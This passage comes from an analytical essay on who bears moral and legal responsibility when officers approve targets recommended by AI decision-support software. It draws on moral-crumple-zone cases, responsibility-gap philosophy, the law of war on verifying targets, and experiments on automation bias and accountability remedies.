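The total amount of blame is therefore not fixed, though people do blame some parties less when there are others to blame. A long review chain could protect its members for this reason. An officer who approved the shed as a target in good faith would probably get less blame from someone who knew about the database clerk, the analyst, the lawyer and the software company. But nothing in these results prevents an inquiry from holding both the officer and the company fully responsible.

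### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, protecting the reputation of the machine and of the people who designed and ran it. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. The term applies only to operators who had limited control over what happened.

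Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no gauge that directly showed the water level, and a misleading reading from another tank led them to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed "human error", meaning a mistake by the operators.

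In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people aboard died. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, set the warning off again. Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

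Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with a sudden emergency after hours of watching screens, the only recognized failure is the pilot's. An army could make the same mistake by certifying targeting software on the condition that a human approves every target, because any wrong strike would then officially be a human error.

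The third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software failed to recognize her as a person, and Uber's system disabled the car's own emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Elish wrote about the case before it ended. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023, the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

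These cases show that operators can attract blame quickly, but they don't always show that the blame was undeserved. Police believed that Vasquez had been streaming a television show, and a driver who was watching the road might have braked in time. French investigators also found that the Air France crew's responses led to the crash. Calling someone a moral crumple zone requires showing that their blame exceeded their control, and Elish has no way of measuring either. Elish also chose cases that fit the idea, with one exception. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and its display wrongly showed technicians that it had not delivered a dose. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because investigators already knew about the software error when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one.

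The experiment with driverless cars is stronger evidence because none of the occupants had any control. Longin and colleagues' finding about a driver is evidence that machines can also reduce an operator's blame, though the driver remained the main person responsible.

Targeting may produce fewer moral crumple zones than flying or driving, because the public rarely learns who approved a strike. The Navy disciplined nobody over the Vincennes, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public still did not know who had given the final approval. Military secrecy can protect an operator from both public blame and deserved accountability, but a court martial or an internal inquiry could still single out the person who carried out the strike.

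### Feeling less responsible and getting the blame

Operators could feel less responsible because a machine helped them and still get most of the blame. The overseers in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment felt much less responsible for a crash when the AI had left them only one action, but nobody asked outsiders whether they agreed. Vignette studies measure outsiders' judgments but can't measure how responsible the driver or the general feels, because both are fictional.

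In the final experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, 601 people judged either themselves or an employee called Jo in the same imagined case of discriminatory lending.

| Teammate | Responsibility people assigned themselves | Responsibility people assigned Jo |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 64 |
| Human | 45 | 55 |

People who judged themselves were more lenient than those who judged Jo, by 8 points with an AI and 10 with a human, so the AI did not widen the gap between self-judgement and blame. However, the two judgements came from different people, and the event was imaginary.

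In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer had one member of each pair make decisions with an automated aid while the other watched. Both then rated how much the decision-maker had contributed to the outcome. Their overall ratings were similar, but the decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system's characteristics rather than their own limits, while the observers made too little allowance for what the system could do. An operator who rightly relied on a good system might therefore seem more responsible to a manager than to themselves.

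Douer and Meyer measured causal contribution, not guilt or blame, and nobody got hurt in their study. None of the studies described here measured both an operator's felt responsibility and outsiders' blame after the same harmful event. Researchers could easily extend Faas and colleagues' experiment to do this by showing recordings of the crashes to a second group and asking how much blame each overseer deserved. They should tell only half of that group how many actions the AI had left available, because people who hear about a real strike seldom know what the officer could see or how many options he or she had.

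## Whether the operator's responsibility is really reduced

An officer who approves a strike and thinks "I did not decide" could be making an excuse or stating a fact. Asking observers whom they blame can't settle which, since observers can be wrong too. Moral responsibility here means deserving praise or blame for an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people are responsible only if they had enough control over what they did and knew enough about it.

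In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame. But if he failed to read an obvious sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill, his ignorance was his own fault, and most philosophers think such ignorance is no excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant.

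### Three officers who approve the shed

Suppose that the shed is a furniture workshop, and that a different officer approves the strike in each of three versions of the story.

One officer had a free afternoon and a set of recent satellite images but never opened them. Because the officer could have checked the images and could have refused to follow the machine, the claim "I did not decide" is false. The officer can truthfully claim not to have known, but skipping the images was a benighting act, meaning an earlier failure that caused the later ignorance.

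Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that people are to blame for leaving themselves ignorant only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. If so, an officer who skipped the images out of habit, without thinking, might not be to blame. Opponents of this view give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though the allergy never came to mind. The opponents have the better case when someone's job is to check, because otherwise officers could avoid blame by never thinking about what they were doing.

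Another officer saw only the name of the site, a recommendation and an "approve" button. This officer could refuse, unlike the drone overseers whose AI left them one action and whose feeling of not having decided was close to the truth. The officer also knew that they did not know what was in the shed. It would be unfair to blame them for failing to spot the workshop, but they chose to approve an attack on a place they knew nothing about. Similarly, the Israeli officers who knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten accepted that risk with each name. Superiors who design such a screen, and know what it leaves out, may deserve more blame than the person who uses it.

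The last officer relied on a colleague who had compared the folder with that week's images, misread them, and reported that nothing had changed. This officer did decide, but is not to blame, because it is reasonable to trust a competent person who has done the check. An officer who merely assumes that somebody looked at the images is much more like the one who left them unopened.

The same test applies to software. An officer's reasons for trusting it to recognize a truck, even if good, don't justify trusting it about the age of a database entry.

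### Do learning machines leave a gap?

Most philosophical work on this subject concerns weapons that choose their own targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that decision-support systems often receive less attention, although they raise similar questions.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). In his account, the operator is ordinarily responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by making the machine predictable. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which terrain is safe and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and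 the programmer's method was sound. He concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for it.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, much like the case Kneer and Christen later gave their participants. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers of the risk, and that in any case an autonomous machine can make choices they did not foresee. The commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for any adult to fully control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death in it, and so concludes that using these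 weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow and Matthias both thought that having a human approve the machine's output would close the responsibility gap. Sparrow accepted that this would work for a while, but expected armies to drop the human as combat sped up. Matthias, discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer, called it a "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but said that nobody would need the machine if experts were available.

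Matthias's remark is too strong. Finding one suspicious shed among a million buildings is much harder than checking it once someone has pointed it out, so a machine can be useful even if a person verifies everything it finds. But Matthias is right about the danger. An army that buys software because it has too few analysts may also have too few to verify what the software finds. The officer who approves the target then takes on the expert's responsibility without having done the analysis.

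Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem could remain even when a human approves the attack. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe, using an AI's interpretation of the radar. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the AI is wrong. Perhaps we can't if the pilot has two seconds to react, but a targeting officer with two days has more time to question the machine. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report. Officers have always had to act on informants and instruments that they couldn't fully understand, and we judge them by whether they had good reason to trust the source. Acting on a machine's recommendation therefore doesn't in itself create a responsibility gap. A gap could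 arise if officers had good reason to trust the software, its makers had been careful, and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Even then, the death would resemble other accidents of war, for which Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame.

### The start button and the chain of command

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) answers the gap argument by arguing that armies already divide responsibility through the chain of command. On this view, if an autonomous weapon operates within that chain, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. Wood (2024) adds that in almost every case at least one person is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon.

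In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman supports this view with a crime that involved no machine. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the Army kept him on duty. Neither Green's guilt nor his leaders' guilt reduces the other. Schieman concludes that commanders answer for their competence as well as their intentions, including their judgement about whom or what they trust with violence. The same reasoning applies to a commander who keeps using targeting software after learning that it is unreliable.

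Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to close the responsibility gap with a thought experiment. A fully automated factory builds cars, but only after a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to do this, because they can do nothing until someone starts them and cannot refuse after that. The person who pressed the button had control and knew that the factory might adapt in unexpected ways. By the same reasoning, Sparrow's commander chose to launch the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

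The argument shows that someone is responsible for starting the machine, but not that this person is responsible for everything that follows. Knowing that something might go wrong is different from knowing that this weapon might bomb men who are surrendering, and philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight has to be for them to be responsible. Calderonio allows at one point that it "may be too much" to hold the person entirely responsible for the altered car, but later concludes that the person assumes full responsibility for the output.

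The start button matters less when a system only recommends targets. A technician may have switched the software on months ago, and no one dies until people approve a target. Calderonio looks for the "last relevant will" behind the harm, which in a review chain would belong to the crew who fire the missile. The crew may know less about the shed than anyone else involved, so the argument could make them a moral crumple zone. The argument is more useful if every approval counts as a start button. Each person is then responsible for their own approval, given what they knew and could have found out.

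### Many hands

Dividing responsibility in this way may still leave no one responsible for some of the harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

Thompson, a political theorist, thinks that individuals get off too lightly. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he takes apart three common excuses:

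- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one official, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. It is especially weak in a review chain where one refusal would have stopped the strike.
- "I didn't know." An official need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. Any targeting officer should expect some old records to be wrong.
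- "I had no choice." This usually means that the official disliked the options. The limits matter, but the official still answers for choosing among the options that were left.

Thompson accepts that even after investigators have rejected every bad excuse, the faults they find can seem too small for the harm that resulted. Suppose the strike on the workshop kills 12 people. A clerk left a record unchanged, an officer skipped a ten-minute check, and a commander asked for too many targets in a week. Each did something wrong, but even together their faults seem small compared with 12 deaths.

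Part of that mismatch also arises when people act alone. A driver who glances at a phone and kills a child has done enormous harm through a small fault. When a group acts, someone can die without any one member being seriously at fault. The clerk may have had 10,000 records to maintain, the officer may have had good reason to think the clerk's work was current, and the commander may never have heard that it was out of date. The arrangement was still dangerous, and people who could have changed it may be to blame for not doing so. Software can make these people harder to identify, because they now include whoever chose its data sources and whoever decided what the screen would show.

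Investigators can also stop trying to identify responsible individuals too soon. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticizes the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting that agencies had not shared information without identifying who had failed to share it. One of the commission's chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown it apart. A targeting inquiry's finding of "systemic failure" may be accurate, but it may also reflect investigators' reluctance to name those responsible.

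### What the law requires

The law makes several people responsible for checking a target. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, anyone who plans or approves an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is military. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state, according to Just Security. If there is doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, though an army that chose its own pace could hardly argue that it had no time. Failing to verify a target is a separate violation from hitting the wrong building.

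Convicting a person of a war crime is much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, and its Article 30 sets the general requirement of intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, even gross negligence is not enough.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the signs of a school at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

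Her argument would work well against one officer who had the images available. It is weaker against a chain of people who each saw a label and no images, because someone can't consciously accept a risk that never occurred to them. Her argument also depends partly on recklessness being sufficient, and Article 30 does not mention recklessness.

When knowledge and decisions are split among several people, an attack can therefore break the law without anyone being guilty of a war crime. The clerk may know that the shed is now a workshop but not that anyone plans to bomb it, while the commander orders the bombing believing it is a rocket store. One person who knew what the clerk knew and did what the commander did could be guilty of a war crime, but a criminal court can't convict the clerk or the commander by adding the other's knowledge to their own. At Minab, too, the analyst who noticed the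 change in 2019 was not among those who approved the strike, as far as anyone has reported. The state is still responsible for what its forces did.

Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. (Just Security gives a stricter test, knowledge or conscious disregard, which the treaty applies to civilian superiors.) "Should have known" seems to cover a careless commander, but if no subordinate had the necessary intent, there is no crime for which the commander can be liable. Software can't be the subordinate who commits the crime either. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command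 responsibility will have to change as armies adopt such systems.

That leaves dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must show that someone culpably failed to do their duty, but not that they intended to hit civilians. The officer who left the satellite images unopened could be guilty, while the one who relied on a colleague's real check probably would not be. But prosecutors must tie the failure to a particular person, and the article covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who neglected the database.

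Responsibility is hardest to judge for the officer who saw only a name and a button. If the procedure required no more than a glance at the screen, an officer who glanced at it followed the procedure. A prosecutor could reply that the officer had a duty to verify the target regardless of the procedure, but would probably have a stronger case against the commander who approved it.

Commanders can also lose their jobs without a conviction. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy relieves her of command without having to prove what she intended, because she is responsible for how the crew works when she isn't there. An army could remove the head of a careless targeting operation on the same principle, though that would not show how much blame they deserved.

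## Designs and procedures meant to keep responsibility with people

An army can remove a commander after a careless strike kills people. It could also change the review chain beforehand, so that people check targets properly and regard the decision as theirs. Careful checking and a sense of responsibility are separate aims, since a reviewer might feel entirely responsible and still miss a mistake. Most tests of the proposed remedies counted mistakes but did not ask people how responsible they felt.

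Nobody seems to have tested any of the remedies on officers who approve real targets. Most participants in the closest tests were civilians, though a few of them did simulated military tasks.

| Remedy | What it is meant to counter | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Making people justify decisions | Automation bias, displacement | Students and airline pilots in flight simulations; students identifying simulated enemies |
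| Recording reasons | Displacement, diffusion | No known direct test |
| Fewer people in the decision | Diffusion | Students in flight simulations |
| One approver who answers for the whole check | Diffusion | Teams of AI agents |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Automation bias | Members of the public judging invented crimes |
| A separate question and source for each reviewer | Diffusion, shared errors | No known direct test |
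| A real option to refuse | Displacement | Volunteers overseeing a simulated delivery drone |
| Showing likely victims | Distance | Milgram's volunteers, who had no screen |
| Showing uncertainty | Automation bias | People using software that recognizes mines |

### Answering for a decision

The best-known test of making people justify themselves is *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Participants did simulated flight tasks with a computer that sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better overall. They benefited when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making a targeting officer explain why the list is so short holds the officer accountable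 for the wrong thing, the number of targets.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Perhaps conscientious pilots feel accountable and check more regardless of what they are told. Officers are probably more like pilots than students in this respect.

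*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes the test closest to targeting, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent, unless they had to account for their performance.

Lerner (2003) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it can reduce bias, do nothing or make matters worse. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites an earlier review which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. Targeting officers usually know what their commander wants, so it might be better for them to answer to an inspector from outside the command who has no interest in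 how many targets they approve. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. It might wear off during a long war.

Having officers write down their reasons is an easier way to make them justify each decision. It would fail if they pasted the same sentence into every folder, or if the software filled in the reason for them. For the shed, "listed as a rocket store" would be true but useless. A better form would require officers to state what evidence shows that the building is still military, and how old that evidence is.

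### Fewer people or more?

Cummings thought that accountability would mostly have to come from an organization's structure and policies, but that designers could at least limit how many people a decision required, which should reduce any loafing that comes from working in a group.

An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives this advice some support. In it, 144 students, working alone or in pairs, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while watching gauges and a map. A computer told them when to respond, but it gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. Although the students knew that the gauges and map were always right and the computer was not, on average they followed more than half of the wrong instructions. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The second student in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems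 to do, so may have been too busy to help.

Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students they must check. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids reduced the average number of wrong instructions the students followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An army could easily add this explanation to its targeting course, though it would leave much of the problem unsolved.

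In an earlier experiment in the report, students who agreed that the computer let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a strong correlation of 0.66 among 39 people. This is rare evidence that people who hand responsibility to a machine make more mistakes. However, the students answered afterwards, so those who had relied on the computer may just have been describing what they did.

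Using fewer people means fewer possible checks. By the reliability formula, three reviewers who loaf can still catch more errors than one careful person, provided they don't all miss the same ones. And an officer working alone could still leave the decision to the computer.

An army could avoid much of this conflict by separating the decision from the checks. One named officer would approve the target and answer for the whole check, while several other people checked different parts of the folder. The officer would need to know who had checked what and have the authority to send the folder back. A similar arrangement worked best in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents, but those agents had no careers to protect and no commander asking for more targets.

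Naming an approver is not enough to keep responsibility with people, since under US doctrine a commander's signature already covers an entire target list. An approver who spent ten minutes on each target could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 targets would take about 21 shifts. If an army won't staff those shifts, the named approver won't know what they are approving.

### Judging separately

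A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer can't simply adopt that answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They were also shown an assessment said to come from an AI, and in the last case this assessment was wrong. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

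Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their verdict. Only 43 per cent of their final verdicts were right, against 34 per cent in the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So asking for an independent judgement doesn't help much if the reviewer can then quietly replace it. The first answer has to stay on the record and affect the final decision. Judging first also has a drawback, because people who saw the AI's answer first did better in the two cases where it was right.

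Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which the first answer does count. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

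The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent, the procedure is right about 83 per cent of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the tiebreaker method on more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. It was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker method did about 12 points worse than the advice method. The team recombined judgements that people had made separately, so the results don't show whether a first reviewer who knew about the tiebreaker would make less effort.

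The procedure treats missing a rocket store and bombing a furniture workshop as equally bad. An army could instead strike only when the person and the machine both identify a building as a target. If the same accuracy rates of 70 and 80 per cent apply to both kinds of building, this rule would wrongly strike 6 per cent of workshops, compared with about 17 per cent under the tiebreak. But it would also miss 44 per cent of real rocket stores, compared with 17 per cent under the tiebreak. Commanders would dislike that and would probably want a way around the rule.

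Neither rule helps if the person and the machine both rely on the nine-year-old database entry, because they would agree and nobody would look again. An army could instead give each reviewer a different question and a different source. One could use recent images to work out what the shed is, and another could use maps and websites to find out who works there. At Minab, the second question would probably have led a reviewer to the school's website. Central Command has since added public information to its process.

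If only one reviewer is assigned a question, that reviewer can't leave it to a colleague, but nobody else will catch their mistakes. The most dangerous question to get wrong is whether the building is what's described in the target folder. It would make sense to give that question to two people who use different sources and can't see each other's answers.

### Refusing, and seeing what might go wrong

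An officer can have a "reject" button without having much freedom to use it. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials can confirm or change its assessment, but they disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, even though only about 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. They may be right to agree more often about prisoners it doesn't class as high-risk. Having a second option made the drone overseers in Faas and colleagues' study feel more responsible, but such an option may not help much if nobody dares to use it.

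Officers may also need a way to say that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with AI advice still withheld judgement only 7 per cent of the time. Targeting software could have a third button that returns a folder for lack of evidence, but it would stop working once supervisors began to count returned folders as delays.

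Another proposal is to reduce officers' distance from victims by showing them who might die in a strike. But Milgram's results suggest that knowing about a victim matters less than being in the same room, and the Israeli officer who knew about a crying baby still approved the bombing. The display could also do harm if it showed no civilians only because nobody had looked for them.

Somewhat better evidence supports telling people how often the machine is wrong. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used recognition software to help them judge whether objects were mines. When the software raised more false alarms, people who didn't know its false-alarm rate also became more inclined to judge that objects were mines, although there were no more mines than before. People who knew the rate did not change much.

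However, an officer can't tell from an average error rate which target is wrong. Officers approved targets despite Lavender's known error rate and, reportedly, despite the warnings on old US records. Disabling the "approve" button until somebody has updated the record might be more effective. Commanders would want to be able to override this in an emergency, and the system should then log who did so and why.

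### Requiring human judgment or certifying the system

The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive is about weapons, so it also fits poorly with software that only suggests targets.

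In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement into law in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon office responsible for testing the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

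These records would help investigators reconstruct a mistake. But the draft, as the association describes it, sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what a person must check. An officer who glanced at each name for 20 seconds could still be supervising the system and able to stop it.

Cummings came to doubt that having a person in control at the last moment offers much protection. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she gives the example of two American fighter pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. People were in control throughout, and one inquiry counted 130 human errors.

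Her alternative, "meaningful human certification", has two parts. A senior person certifies in advance that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which forces may attack it. Separately, the weapon's makers and the military prove by testing that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thought Tomahawk missiles already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. She also wanted to end the legal protection that US weapons makers have when their products cause accidents in battle.

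Cummings's 2019 position is closer to her 2006 one than it seems. In 2006 she feared that an interface would let officers avoid a decision, and in 2019 she wanted people to make the decision earlier, when they had time to think. But the Minab school was a fixed building that planners could have studied for weeks, and it was still hit. The Tomahawk seems to have gone where people sent it, so certifying the weapon would not have helped, and certifying the target would have depended on the same reviewers and records that failed. Certification could also give officers another excuse, if they reason that a certified system must be right about a target.

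### Scapegoats and distress

Naming an approver also gives investigators someone convenient to blame. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. Having enough time and the power to refuse would keep an approver from being a moral crumple zone, but an hour to check 300 names would not be enough.

Fear of blame could also make approvers less willing to overrule the machine, as the study of jurors and medical AI suggests. An army could reduce this fear by judging approvers on how they checked a target, not on whether the strike turned out well. A record of what was on the screen would then protect officers who checked carefully, as well as exposing carelessness.

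The objection that naming people will add to their distress is harder to answer. Sharing responsibility did not spare Heather Linebaugh from guilt, but having sole responsibility might be worse. None of the studies of these remedies measured this. If the most conscientious approvers leave because they can't bear the work, the checks will get worse too.

Some institutions have spread responsibility on purpose. Firing squads have sometimes included one rifle loaded with a blank, so that each member could believe someone else had killed the prisoner. But a court had already decided that the prisoner would die. Members of a review chain are still deciding whether to kill anyone, so making them feel less responsible could lead them to overlook a reason not to.
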